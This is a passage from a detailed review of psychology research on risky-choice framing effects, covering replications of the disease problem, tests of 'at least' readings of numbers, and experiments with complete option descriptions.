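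The survey was large but not representative. The researchers recruited through social media, nearly three quarters of the participants were women, and about a fifth lived in Finland. The framing effect varied between countries, although a country's income did not clearly predict it.

Rachev and colleagues expected a larger effect than in Many Labs because they thought anxious people are more sensitive to wording. Within the survey, people under more stress showed a larger effect, but each additional standard deviation of stress added only about 0.02 to *d*. American participants were about 0.2 standard deviations more stressed than Americans had been in 2009. On those figures, stress explains almost none of the difference between 0.60 and 0.69.

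### Varying the problem

DeKay and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, tested whether the framing effect in the disease problem depends on there being 600 lives at stake or a one-in-three chance of saving them, which exact replications cannot show. They used a metastudy, in which experimenters list the features of a problem that could vary, choose some of the many possible combinations, and test each on a few people. Each of these small experiments has too few participants to be informative alone, but analysing them together gives an average effect and an estimate of how much each feature changes it.

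DeKay and colleagues ran three metastudies with 2,338 participants in all. In the first, the average gap between frames was about 26 percentage points, and it changed little with most of the features the researchers varied. The options affected human lives, animals, crops or money, and the amounts at stake ranged from a tenth to ten times the usual figure. The 13 probabilities were written as fractions, percentages or words. These domains, probabilities and number formats alone make 156 problems. The researchers also varied the order and layout of the options and whether the two had equal expected values.

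The framing effect was up to twice as large when a slightly risky option replaced the sure one. This result went against prospect theory, which predicts a smaller effect because the certainty effect applies only when one option is certain.

The effect was also smaller when the probability in the gamble was extreme, such as 1% or 99%. A follow-up with 807 people, reported in *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, found the same pattern, as did an analysis that combined it with earlier data (2,518 people in total). The effect at extreme probabilities was still sizeable. In a much smaller experiment, *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, the effect seemed to disappear when a gain was unlikely, with 46% of people gambling in the gain frame and 42% in the loss frame. When a gain was likely, the figures were 29% and 79%. But each percentage came from only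 about two dozen people, too few to distinguish a small effect from none.

The 1999 meta-analysis found no sign that the usual pattern reverses at low probabilities, although the 1992 version of prospect theory implies that it should. The follow-up tested five theories of choice, including prospect theory, against seven features of its data, and none accounted for all seven.

### A shift or a reversal

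Most of the figures so far measure a shift, meaning that more people choose the risky option in the loss frame than in the gain frame. Tversky and Kahneman also found a reversal, meaning that the majority chose a different option in each frame, but an experiment can find a shift without a reversal.

Kühberger illustrates this with an imaginary experiment that has 30 people in each frame. Ten choose the sure option in the gain frame and three choose it in the loss frame. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.029, so the experimenter can report a significant framing effect. But 20 of the 30 people in the gain frame gamble, although prospect theory predicts that they will avoid the risk. Comparing each group with an even split instead shows a strong preference for risk in the loss frame and no preference for safety in the gain frame.

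If the descriptions are equivalent, a shift in choices between frames is enough to contradict expected utility theory, which allows any share of people to gamble but requires that share to be the same in both frames. Prospect theory makes the stronger prediction that, at odds like those in the disease problem, people will prefer the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other.

On average, the studies in the 1999 meta-analysis found a reversal, with 63% choosing the sure option in the gain frame and 59% gambling in the loss frame. Some recent work finds only a shift. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) analysed the choices of 1,697 American adults who resembled the census population in most respects but were better educated. Most read altered wordings. The 118 who read the standard wording each made four choices,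 about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. They took the risky option 23.8% of the time in the gain frame and 47.5% of the time in the loss frame, so they clearly preferred safety in the first and were about evenly divided in the second. The difference, converted as before, gives a *d* of about 0.59, almost exactly the Many Labs figure, so an effect size cannot show whether the majority changed sides.

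Framing also shifts professionals' preferences, but only slightly. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments in Norway with 1,337 people, including financial advisers, municipal leaders and hospital leaders. The problems concerned pensions, layoffs and pay, and participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one). In every experiment, the average was 0.3 to 0.4 points higher in the loss frame, but it stayed below the midpoint of 5 in both frames. The financial advisers, for example, averaged 3.16 in the gain frame and 3.48 in the loss frame. Preferences did not differ consistently between people deciding for themselves and people deciding for a client or colleague.

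Dividing these differences by the spread of the ratings gives a *d* of about 0.15 to 0.18. This does not show that experience protects people from framing, because each participant answered both versions in one session, which may have encouraged consistency. A mixed sample of employees and leaders from many organisations also showed the same size of effect as the specialists.

### Who is more susceptible

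Time pressure seems to increase the framing effect, and instructions to deliberate reduce it. This fits the view, often held by psychologists, that framing works on people who answer quickly and intuitively. But questionnaires that measure whether someone generally thinks intuitively or analytically do not consistently predict who will be swayed, and skill with numbers makes little difference.

Age changes the framing effect slightly at most. Best and Charness pooled 18 studies with more than 3,000 people and found that younger adults took more risks than older ones in the gain frame, mainly when the problem involved small sums of money or many deaths. They found no age difference in the loss frame.

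Having seen the problem before makes a clearer difference. In the COVIDiSTRESS survey, the framing effect was about 0.15 smaller in *d* among the 6,946 people who said they recognised the disease problem than among those who did not. The framing still affected people who recognised the problem, and some of them may not have remembered its point.

Susceptibility to framing may not be a stable trait. *All framing effects are not created equal* reports a gambling task in which about 150 people gambled 53.8% of the time in the negative frame and 42.3% in the positive one. The strength of the effect on a person in this task poorly predicted its strength on another classic measure. In *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal?*, Thibodeau and Flusberg found no relationship between people's susceptibility to risky-choice framing and their susceptibility to metaphor framing, in which they read about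 an issue through one metaphor or another. This was true in both the United States and India. These results may partly reflect poor measurement, because one or two choices reveal little about a person's general tendencies.

### Food labels and health messages

The evidence on attribute framing is thinner. The main pooled estimate comes from Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021), who combined 76 effects from 25 studies on food. People responded more favourably to the positive wording, with an average *d* of 0.47. The effect was much larger on what people thought of the food (0.82) than on what they intended to do about it (0.05). A label like "75% lean" may improve people's opinion of the beef without making them much more likely to buy it.

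Goal framing has even less effect. In meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen, changing a message from describing the benefits of acting to describing the disadvantages of not acting altered its persuasiveness by about 0.10. A 2021 meta-analysis of 24 randomised trials on cancer found that messages about losses led to slightly more screening and self-examination in the short term, which fits Meyerowitz and Chaiken's result, but had no effect on attitudes or intentions.

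In a larger test during the pandemic, Dorison, Lerner and colleagues (2022) compared messages in 84 countries that framed health advice as a gain (wearing a mask saves lives) or a loss (not wearing one may lead to deaths). The loss messages made people more anxious but had little or no effect on the policies they supported or the precautions they planned to take. The framing effect in the disease problem is therefore a poor guide to how much a public health campaign can gain by rewording its advice.

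### The limit of repetition

Many Labs and COVIDiSTRESS kept Tversky and Kahneman's descriptions of the two programmes and found that people who read "200 people will be saved" reliably choose differently from people who read "400 people will die". These results do not show that both groups understood the same facts. If Mandel is right that many readers take "200" to mean "at least 200", the two groups were comparing different outcomes, and every replication that keeps the wording would reproduce the misunderstanding. A larger sample makes the estimate of the difference in choices more precise, but testing whether both groups were judging the same thing requires changing the wording or asking people what they took it to mean.

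## Experiments on how people read the numbers in the options

Mandel tried both methods in three experiments published in 2014. Linguists call "at least 200" a lower-bound reading of "200", because 200 is the lowest value the speaker allows for.

People often read numbers as minimums. If an exam requires 60 points, a student with 75 has passed. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, cites evidence that even five-year-olds understand some numbers this way. Fisher explains in *Rationalising Framing Effects* (2020) that linguists disagree about where this reading comes from. Laurence Horn and Stephen Levinson think "200" basically means "at least 200" and that context often narrows it to the exact figure. Richard Breheny thinks it basically means "exactly 200" and that context sometimes loosens it. Geurts thinks number words have both senses, and Robyn Carston thinks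 context determines which one applies. All of these theories allow "at least 200" in some settings, so none rules out Mandel's suggestion.

### What follows from "at least"

If people read the numbers as lower bounds, the sure option saves at least 200 people in the gain frame and at most 200 in the loss frame. This reading hardly changes the gamble, because each of its outcomes covers all 600 people and its two probabilities add up to one. The gamble still saves 200 people on average in both frames.

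Suppose someone cares only about the expected number of survivors and guesses that the true figure will be 30 above the minimum in the description. In the gain frame, they expect the sure option to save 230 people, which is better than the gamble's expected 200. In the loss frame, they expect the sure option to leave 430 dead and 170 alive, which is worse than the gamble. It is then sensible for them to choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. Explaining these choices doesn't require an S-shaped value function, and they don't violate description invariance, because the two sure options, read this way, are different programmes.

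Fisher argues that Mandel's account excuses people's choices only if it is reasonable to read the number as a lower bound. If that reading is a mistake, people who adopt it are choosing sensibly between options they have misunderstood. Readers of the disease problem are told to assume that the figures are "exact scientific estimates", and a speaker who knew that more than 200 people would live would normally say so. But the figures are still estimates, and the sure option leaves some people's fate unstated while the gamble does not. A reader could take this as a hint that the sure option's outcome is less settled.

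### Adding "exactly"

The simplest way to stop people reading the numbers as minimums is to write "exactly 200 people will be saved" and "exactly 400 people will die". In Mandel's first experiment, each participant saw both frames, with unrelated tasks in between. Framing had no significant effect on people whose sure options contained "exactly", but a large effect on those whose sure options contained "at least".

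In the second experiment, each person saw one frame of a scenario in which 600 people were stranded in a war-torn region. With the ordinary wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant.

That does not show that "exactly" removed the effect. Each group had only about 38 people, so the 16-point effect has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The result is compatible with no framing effect, but also with one as large as the ordinary wording produced. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) point out that the fall from 32 to 16 points was not significant either (p = 0.293).

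Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They found a strong framing effect when the options included "exactly" (p < 0.001). They also did not reproduce Mandel's result on the measure Mandel had emphasised, a rating of how strongly people preferred one option. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn then told them that he ran the problem in class every year with "exactly" in the text. Over the latest two years, with 250 students in all, 63% chose the certain option when it was worded as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting 400 die.

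Mandel replied in *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference* (2013). According to Fisher, the reply fairly points out that the two sets of results do not differ significantly from each other, even though only one contains a significant framing effect. Mandel also noticed that, oddly, participants in the new data responded in much the same way to "exactly" and "at least". Perhaps they skimmed over the extra word. If so, the replication is weaker evidence about exact readings than it seems.

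In 2016, Chick, Reyna and Corbin used the "exactly" options from Mandel's second experiment, but added instructions and questionnaires before the task to establish that the numbers were exact. They still found a framing effect. This is better evidence than adding the word alone, since participants were very unlikely to miss that the numbers were exact. Reyna is one of the originators of fuzzy-trace theory, a rival explanation in which people choose by the rough gist of the options, so the result favoured her position, as the 2014 result had favoured Mandel's.

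Mandel later found the effect with "exactly" too. In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, Mandel and Kapler (2018) asked people to imagine that a $600 investment had gone bad. They could "keep exactly one-third ($200)" of it for sure or take a one-third chance of keeping everything. The loss frame described the same sure option as losing exactly two-thirds ($400). The effect appeared among 190 undergraduates and again among 316 Mechanical Turk workers, with a combined *d* of 0.42. Mandel and Kapler attributed the earlier null result to its sample size of 76. In that sample, 58% of people had made the choice expected under their frame, compared with 62% and 58% in the new experiments.

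The effect also holds in German. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, gave 52 German-speaking students both frames of Mandel's war scenario, separated by word puzzles and other distractions. They put *genau*, German for "exactly", before the number in the sure option and the probabilities in the gamble.

| Test with "exactly" | People | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Gap in points |
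|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel's second experiment | 76 | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes | 250 | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Mandel and Kapler, undergraduates | 190 | 75% | 51% | 24 |
| Mandel and Kapler, online workers | 316 | 65% | 48% | 17 |
| Claus and Walch | 52 | 52% | 35% | 17 |

Four of the five gaps are smaller than the 27-point gap in Many Labs, where the sure option had its ordinary wording, so "exactly" may weaken the effect somewhat. But these experiments also differ from Many Labs in their scenarios, participants and designs, and only Mandel's 2014 experiment has figures for both wordings from the same pool of people. In both investment experiments, people tended to prefer the safe option in the gain frame and split about evenly in the loss frame, so the framing shifted their choices but did not clearly reverse them.

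Claus and Walch also tested a rating-style problem, in which the same students imagined managing a research department and deciding whether to give a team more money. When exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had been successful, 92% approved the request, compared with 65% when exactly 20 had been unsuccessful. Framing effects can apparently occur with exact numbers in problems without a gamble too.

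### "At most" and "up to"

Other small words allow a sharper test of Mandel's idea because they change the range of possible outcomes in known ways. "At most 200 people will be saved" and "up to 200 people will be saved" both set a ceiling of 200, so fewer than 200 people might survive. If the same wording sets a ceiling of 400 on deaths, more than 200 might survive. If people choose by the range, the usual framing effect should therefore reverse under either phrase.

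Claus and Walch gave each of 101 students one of the two phrases, in German, and again showed them both frames. With "at most", the effect did reverse, as 42% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 56% in the loss frame. With "up to", the usual pattern remained, at 59% and 45%. The students' estimates of the lowest and highest possible numbers did not differ between the phrases, so the estimated range cannot easily explain the difference in their choices.

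The phrases do differ in tone. "It's good that up to 200 people will be saved" sounds normal, but with "at most 200" it sounds callous. Claus and Walch suggest that "at most 200 will be saved" makes readers think of the people who will not be, and that readers respond to whichever part of the outcome is prominent. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between the phrases was only just significant and each phrase's own gap of about 14 points came from roughly 50 people. The funding problem gave a similar contrast with 94 other students. Approval under "up to" was 89% in the positive frame and 69% in the negative one, while approval under "at most" was 67% and 71%.

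An earlier experiment by Berry Claus fits both explanations. The framing effect disappeared when Claus compared "more than 200 people will survive" with "fewer than 400 people will die". Out of 600 people, both descriptions allow the same outcomes, so anybody choosing by the range should treat them alike. But "fewer than 400 will die" also sounds better than "400 will die", which could remove the framing effect without any change in how people read the numbers.

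### Asking people what they understood

In Mandel's third experiment, participants chose an option and then said whether they had taken the number in the sure option to mean "at most", "exactly" or "at least" that many. Of those who saw the ordinary wording, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among people who answered "at least". Most participants (76%) chose the option that was better under their own interpretation.

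This is the strongest evidence for the lower-bound account, but it includes very few exact readers. *When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024) reports that only 50 people saw the ordinary wording, and 30% of them, or 15 people, were exact readers. With seven or eight of them in each frame, a standard test could detect only a gap of more than about 50 points. Finding no gap in so small a group is weak evidence on whether exact readers are immune to framing.

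Participants' answers changed sensibly with context. When the sure option spelled out that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the share who read the number as "at least" fell to 24%, and the share who read it as "exactly" rose to 59%. The framing effect on choices also disappeared, although DeKay has since found a framing effect with complete descriptions.

In another version, Mandel told participants that only 200 doses of vaccine were available. Most people (71%) then took "200 will be saved" as a maximum, and 64% took "400 will die" as a minimum. Under both readings, no more than 200 people can live, so the lower-bound account predicts no framing effect. Jou, Shanteau and Harris had found none in 1996, when they told participants that a scarce substance could treat only 200 of the 600 patients. But a story about a shortage also makes it obvious what happens to the other 400,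 and that alone might have eliminated the effect.

Mandel's question came just after people had made a choice, and Claus and Walch object that some may have picked the reading that justified it. Someone who had taken the sure option in the gain frame had a reason to say afterwards that "200" meant "at least 200". In a 2022 experiment, Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question. This time 79% reported an exact reading, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among the rest. The delay creates another problem, because people may forget how they first understood a sentence and report how they would understand it now. Even so, the share reporting an "at least" reading fell from 64% in Mandel's experiment to at most 21% in Claus's, so Mandel's figure is weak evidence for a claim about what most readers think.

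In their first two experiments, Mandel and Kelly inferred how people read the number from their estimates instead of asking them directly. Participants read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in a war zone, such as "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive", and then estimated the exact number who would survive or die. If people read "half" as exactly half, their estimates should centre on 500 in both frames. If they read it as at least half, they should expect more than 500 survivors when told that half are likely to survive, and fewer than 500 when told that half are likely to die.

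In the first experiment, with 902 people, the average estimates were 554 survivors in the survival frame and 465 in the death frame. When the forecast called the outcome unlikely, the order reversed, with averages of 424 in the survival frame and 633 in the death frame. This is the expected result if people took the forecast to mean that "at least half" was unlikely. Two further experiments, with 431 and 755 people, gave the same general pattern. It held even for a forecast about how many of 1,000 babies would be boys or girls, where neither outcome is good or bad. People whose estimates fitted the lower-bound reading were no worse with numbers than the others, and in some comparisons slightly better, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

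Between 60% and 69% of people, depending on the experiment and scenario, gave estimates that fitted the lower-bound reading. This overstates how many held that reading, because someone who thinks "half" means "about half" and guesses above or below 500 at random would also fit it half of the time. If everyone without the lower-bound reading guessed this way, only about 20 to 40% of people would need to hold it to produce these figures.

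The third experiment also asked people what "half" meant, and this time the list of answers included "roughly half". It was the most common choice in every scenario, at 40 to 43%, compared with 19 to 26% for "at least half" and 15 to 19% for "exactly half". Mandel's 2014 question didn't include "roughly", so anyone who understood "200" as "200 or so" had to pick something else. Mandel and Kelly suggest that many people have in mind something like "about half, and if not, then probably more". A reader with that idea would expect slightly more survivors in the gain frame and slightly more deaths in the loss frame, so even a vague reading could push choices in the usual direction.

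### What the two methods can miss

Adding "exactly" to the options and asking people how they read the numbers test different claims. If people who know that the numbers are exact still choose differently in the two frames, the lower-bound reading is not necessary for a framing effect. The experiments with "exactly" support that conclusion fairly well, especially the one by Chick, Reyna and Corbin. But they cannot show how people read the ordinary wording, where the lower-bound reading could still add to the effect. The word "exactly" may also make the forecast seem odd, since nobody can normally promise that exactly 400 people will die, and readers may then trust it less or think about it harder.

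Asking people what they took the numbers to mean does address the ordinary wording, but it relies on their having settled on a meaning before they were asked. The experimenter also does not assign the readings, so people who read "200" as "at least 200" may differ from exact readers in other ways that affect their choices. A larger framing effect among them would therefore not prove that the reading caused it. An experiment could avoid this problem by training randomly chosen people to use one reading and then testing them on the ordinary wording, with enough exact readers in each frame to detect an effect of normal size.

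Money problems provide a check that depends on neither method. A stated payment is hard to read as a minimum, since someone offered a sure $30 expects exactly $30. Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game also has the same prizes as the one-stage version. Reading the prizes as minimums would change both versions alike, so the framing effect, in which more people chose the $30 in the two-stage version, must have another source. The lower-bound reading is a more plausible explanation for framing effects in forecasts about lives, where the true number could turn out higher.

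It probably explains part of the gap in the disease problem for some readers, but nobody has measured how much. The word "exactly" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400 people, and some readers may never do the subtraction.

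## Experiments that give both frames the same complete information

In the disease problem, the description of the risky option covers every possible outcome, while the description of the sure option mentions only the 200 people who will be saved or only the 400 who will die. The two frames therefore differ both in their verb, "saved" or "die", and in whether they state the good or the bad part of the sure option. Either difference could produce the framing effect.

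Experimenters can remove the second difference by using complete descriptions, which state both parts of the outcome. In the gain frame, the sure option becomes "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". In the loss frame, it becomes "200 people will not die and 400 people will die". These descriptions are also matched, meaning that both frames mention the same parts. If the framing effect depends on leaving out part of the outcome, people should choose alike in both frames.

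### Completing and cutting the options

In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) describes experiments from 1995 in which completing the description of the sure option eliminated the framing effect. Another 1995 version described the sure option only by what would not happen. In the gain frame, 400 people would not be saved, and in the loss frame, 200 people would not die. According to DeKay, this reversed the effect, so more people gambled in the gain frame than in the loss frame. The frames still used "saved" and "die", so the verb apparently mattered less than which part of the outcome people read about. Most later experiments with complete descriptions, including Mandel's in 2014, also found no framing effect.

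In 2010, Kühberger and Carmen Tanner left the sure option unchanged and removed parts of the risky one. They gave 558 people from the United States, Germany and other European countries four environmental problems, one of them about a disease that threatened 12 species of fish in a lake. The sure option was that 4 species would survive (the gain frame) or that 8 would die (the loss frame). One group read both outcomes of the gamble, as usual. A second group read the gamble without its zero outcome, in which no species survived (or, in the loss frame, no species died). A third group read only the zero outcome, such as a 2/3 probability that no species would survive.

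*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. The table shows the percentage of choices that were for the gamble.

| Outcomes of the gamble that people read | 2010, gain frame | 2010, loss frame | China, gain frame | China, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| All but the zero outcome | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
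| Only the zero outcome | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

Omitting the zero outcome eliminated the framing effect in both experiments, while presenting only the zero outcome increased it to between 45 and 55 percentage points.

Prospect theory does not explain why the effect disappeared. The theory gives saving nobody a value of zero, so deleting that outcome does not change the gamble's value, and the effect should persist. It should also persist if people fill in the missing outcome for themselves, because they would then be choosing between the original options.

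Zhou and colleagues nevertheless warn against rejecting prospect theory on these results, because the theory doesn't specify what people infer when part of an option is missing. People told only of a 1/3 chance that all the fish will survive might assume that a few would survive otherwise, while people told only of a 2/3 chance that all the fish will die might assume that some would die otherwise. The first inference makes the gamble more attractive and the second less so, which matches the shift in people's choices. Prospect theory could accommodate the results with an extra assumption of this kind, but it did not predict them.

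Two further experiments by Zhou and colleagues varied the numbers. One gave 892 people gambles with a 25%, 47% or 72% chance of success. At each probability, the gap between frames was about 5 points or less when the gamble's description left out the zero outcome, and about 50 points or more when it gave only the zero outcome. In the other, 906 people decided about children made ill by polluted water. The sure option always saved the health of 10 children, and the gamble had a 25% chance of saving 32, 40 or 48, for an average of 8, 10 or 12. With the usual wording, 44%, 49% and 50% of people chose the gamble in the gain frame, compared with 70%, 63% and 70% in the loss frame.

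If people were multiplying the numbers by their probabilities, they should have responded more strongly than that when the gamble improved by half. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people simplify the numbers before they choose. However, each participant answered all three problems in one session, and some may have repeated their first answer because the questions looked the same.

### "Some" against "none"

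Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna developed with Charles Brainerd, describes one way people might simplify. It holds that people remember information both exactly and as a rough gist, and choose by the roughest gist that can settle the question. The roughest gist of a number is whether it is "some" or "none". If both options amount to "some", people move to a finer distinction, such as "more" and "less", and use exact numbers only when simpler distinctions don't settle the question.

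In the gain frame of the disease problem, people compare "some people will be saved" with "some people will be saved or no people will be saved". Both options include saving some people, so the choice depends on the gamble's other possible outcome, saving no one. That is worse than saving some people, which favours the sure option. In the loss frame, people compare "some people will die" with "some people will die or no people will die". Here the possibility that nobody dies favours the gamble.

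This explains the results of removing parts of the gamble's description. Without the zero outcome, both options have the same gist, which gives people no reason to prefer either. When only the zero outcome is left, the contrast in the gain frame is sharpest, because people compare "some saved" with "none saved".

Fisher argues that fuzzy-trace theory is coherent only if "some" means "some and possibly all". According to the theory, people simplify the best outcome of the gamble, in which all 600 people at risk are saved, to "some people will be saved", so "some" has to allow for all of them. The word is not always used this way. "Some of the guests stayed for dinner" suggests that others left, but the instruction "if some of the milk has gone off, throw it away" still applies when all of it has.

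But the sure options then differ in meaning. "Some and possibly all will be saved" allows for everyone living and rules out everyone dying, while "some and possibly all will die" does the opposite. People who read the options this way have a reason to prefer the sure option in the gain frame, much as they would if they read "200" as "at least 200". Fisher concludes that supporters of fuzzy-trace theory must accept that such readings produce part of the framing effect, and that they must drop or refine their claim that people see the two sure options as equivalent, and with it the claim that framing effects are irrational.

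Supporters might reply that people see from the exact numbers that the options are equivalent but still choose by the gist. This would be the kind of refinement Fisher asks for, and supporters could still call such people irrational for ignoring something they know. But it would not address Fisher's other doubt, about whether people routinely reduce numbers to "some". In an experiment by Panizza and colleagues, people treated "two" differently from "some" even though they could have completed the task by treating the words alike.

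### Good parts and bad parts

Tombu and Mandel (2015), in *When Does Framing Influence Preferences, Risk Perceptions, and Risk Attitudes?*, proposed that people compare options by whether the outcomes spelled out in each are good or bad, rather than by numbers or by "some" and "none". In this explicated valence account, people prefer the sure option in the gain frame because its description is entirely good, while the gamble's is mixed. In the loss frame, they prefer the gamble because its description is still mixed, while the sure option's is entirely bad.

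The account also explains the reversal of 1995. "400 people will not be saved" is bad news even though it contains the word "saved", and "200 people will not die" is good news even though it contains the word "die". People should therefore gamble more after reading the first, and they did. Tombu and Mandel ran two experiments of their own and correctly predicted when framing effects would appear, disappear and reverse. The wording changed how risky people thought the options were but not their attitudes to risk, whereas prospect theory attributes framing effects to a change in those attitudes.

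Kühberger and Gradl found further support in 2013 by asking people to evaluate each option on its own. The framing changed evaluations of the sure option but had little effect on those of the gamble. This fits the idea that people respond to the stated parts, because the gamble includes both a good and a bad outcome in either frame. Kühberger suggests that the disease problem may therefore be a special case of attribute framing, in which people choose based on their opinion of the sure option.

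Fuzzy-trace theory works less well for statements containing "not". In a formal version of the theory by Broniatowski and Reyna, "none saved" counts as a case of "some saved". DeKay points out the strange implication that people should prefer "no people will be saved" to "some people will not be saved".

### Eighteen descriptions

By this time, experimenters had tried only a few of the possible wordings. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, by DeKay and Dou, describes a framework in which the description of each option can include its good part, its bad part or both. Three descriptions of the sure option and three of the gamble make nine pairs in each frame. Comparing each gain-frame pair with each loss-frame pair gives 81 possible tests of framing, but only nine of these are matched. A review by Broniatowski and Reyna had covered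 seven of the 81.

Dou (2019) reanalysed the studies in that review, adjusting for which parts people had read, and found that the remaining effect of the frame was small and not quite significant (p = 0.062). The missing parts therefore seemed to explain nearly all of the framing effect. But most of those studies used the standard disease problem, in which the frame and the missing part always change together, so statistical adjustment can do little to separate their effects.

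DeKay and Dou therefore tested all 18 pairs in an experiment published in 2024, with 906 people recruited online and 521 undergraduates. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and the same pair set the wording of the options in all four.

DeKay and Dou used the explicated valence account to score each choice between a sure option and a gamble. Each option's description gets +1 if it includes only the good part of the option, −1 if it includes only the bad part and 0 if it includes both. The score for the choice is the gamble's value minus the sure option's value, and a higher score predicts more gambling.

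In the classic gain frame, the gamble is described completely (0) and the sure option only by its good part (+1), so the score is 0 − 1 = −1. In the classic loss frame, the sure option is described only by its bad part (−1), so the score is 0 − (−1) = +1. The predicted framing effect is half the difference between these scores, which is 1. When both options are described completely, the score is 0 − 0 = 0 in each frame, so the predicted effect is zero.

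The scores predicted people's choices very well in both samples. DeKay and Dou could make the framing effect larger than usual, remove it or reverse it, depending on which two pairs they compared. But at any given score, people still gambled more in the loss frame than in the gain frame. In the online sample, the effect appeared even when both options were complete, although every version of the valence account and of fuzzy-trace theory that they tested predicted no effect in that case.

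This last result came from only 59 online participants and 38 students who chose between complete descriptions, and the effect was not significant among the students. The result also contradicted most earlier studies. DeKay and Dou always listed the sure option first, which can sometimes make framing effects larger.

### The larger replication

DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, varied which option came first and assigned many more people to the complete descriptions. The 477 people who chose between complete options gambled 25.0% of the time in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame, a gap of about 10 percentage points. The gap for the standard wording was about 24 points.

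Converted from the odds as before, these gaps give a *d* of about 0.26 for the complete descriptions and 0.59 for the standard ones. DeKay and Dou compared the two effects in log odds and describe the effect with complete descriptions as half as large as the standard one. In percentage points, it is a little less than half as large. The effect with complete descriptions was statistically significant overall (p < 0.001), whichever option came first, and in three of the four scenarios.

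The next table gives the scores and results for six of the 81 comparisons.

| How the experimenter described the options | Score, gain frame | Score, loss frame | Gambled, gain frame | Gambled, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | −1 | +1 | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options complete | 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Standard sure option, gamble without its zero outcome | 0 | 0 | 36.7% | 29.6% |
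| Standard sure option, gamble with only its zero outcome | −2 | +2 | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| "400 not saved" or "200 do not die", gamble complete | +1 | −1 | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| "400 not saved" or "200 do not die", gamble with only its non-zero outcome | +2 | −2 | 62.0% | 20.7% |

An experimenter can produce a gap of 71 points in the usual direction, or 41 points in the opposite one, by choosing which parts of the outcome to mention. Anyone who reads that "framing" moved choices by a large amount should therefore check whether both groups read about the same parts.

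When the descriptions gave both parts of each option, most people chose the sure option in both frames, 75% in the gain frame and 65% in the loss frame. Framing still shifted choices, but there was no sign of the risk seeking that prospect theory predicts in the loss frame.

All nine matched comparisons showed a gap in the usual direction, from 2 to 20 points, and seven were significant. The other two thirds or so of DeKay's participants read incomplete descriptions, but their answers are also evidence on the same question, because both descriptions in a matched comparison mention the same parts, even when they leave something out.

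Many earlier experiments found no effect with complete descriptions. DeKay mentions differences in country, recruitment and procedure as possible reasons (in one study, people watched videos of balls rolling down tracks). The simplest explanation is that those experiments were too small. Most had fewer than 100 people choosing between complete descriptions. If the true rates were 25% in one frame and 35% in the other, an experiment with 50 people in each frame making one choice each would detect the difference only about one time in five. A string of null results is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence that the effect was absent.

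### Why "at least" does not explain what is left

Complete descriptions specify the same outcome in both frames, even if a reader treats each number as a lower bound. Suppose 600 people are at risk and a reader takes "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" to mean "at least 200" and "at least 400". Both can be true only if exactly 200 are saved. The same reasoning applies to "200 people will not die and 400 people will die". Reading both numbers as maximums also gives exactly 200 survivors.

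Some readers may not combine the two numbers. When Mandel used complete descriptions, 24% of participants still said they had understood the number as "at least". For this group alone to produce a 10-point gap, its members would have to gamble about 41 points more often in the loss frame than in the gain frame. This is possible, but it would be a much larger effect than DeKay found with the standard wording.

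The matched comparisons with incomplete descriptions provide a second check. In one, the sure option was that 200 people are saved in the gain frame, and that 200 people do not die in the loss frame. The gamble was also described only by its good outcome. A reader who adds "at least" to these descriptions gets the same minimum number of survivors in both frames. People still chose the gamble 36.7% of the time in the gain frame and 52.2% in the loss frame.

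These results concern only the effect that remains in matched comparisons. DeKay also scored every description by whether an "at least" reading would make the option better or worse, and these scores were identical to the valence scores. "At least 200 saved" is better than "200 saved", just as a description with only the good part sounds better than a mixed one. The success of the scores across the 18 pairs is therefore no evidence that people respond to good and bad parts rather than to implied minimums.

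One result hints at an effect of valence. People's choices depended nearly twice as much on which parts of the gamble they read about as on which parts of the sure option. If implied minimums explained this difference, people should read incomplete descriptions of the gamble as minimums at least as often as incomplete descriptions of the sure option, but Mandel had found that they do so less often.

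### What complete descriptions leave different

Two complete descriptions can state the same numbers and still differ in tone. In the gain frame, the bad part of the sure option is "400 people will not be saved", which sounds milder than "400 people will die" in the loss frame. The good part also sounds better in the gain frame, where it is "200 people will be saved" rather than "200 people will not die".

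Kühberger and Tanner had remarked that "some people will not be saved" seems less bad than "no one will be saved". DeKay built this into the scores by letting the data determine how strongly people respond to a sure outcome worded with "not". The best estimate was that "400 people will not be saved" counts as −0.23 instead of −1, and "200 people will not die" as +0.23 instead of +1.

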